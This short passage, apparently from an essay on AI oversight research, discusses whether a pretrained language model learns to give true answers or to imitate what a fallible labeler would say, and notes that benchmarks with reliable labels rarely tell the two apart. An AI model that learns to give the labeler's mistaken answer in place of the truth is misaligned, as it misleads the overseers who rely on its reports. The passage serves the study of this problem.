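For language models, pretraining makes the comparison harder. A model that already represents which statements are true may need only a very short addition to its existing computation to give correct answers at every level of difficulty. But giving the answer that the labeler would give might take an equally short addition. The two rules agree on easy questions that the labeler can answer correctly but would give different answers on questions that the labeler gets wrong, and benchmarks with reliable human labels contain few of those. Hase and colleagues note that their results may not extend to questions that people can't label reliably.
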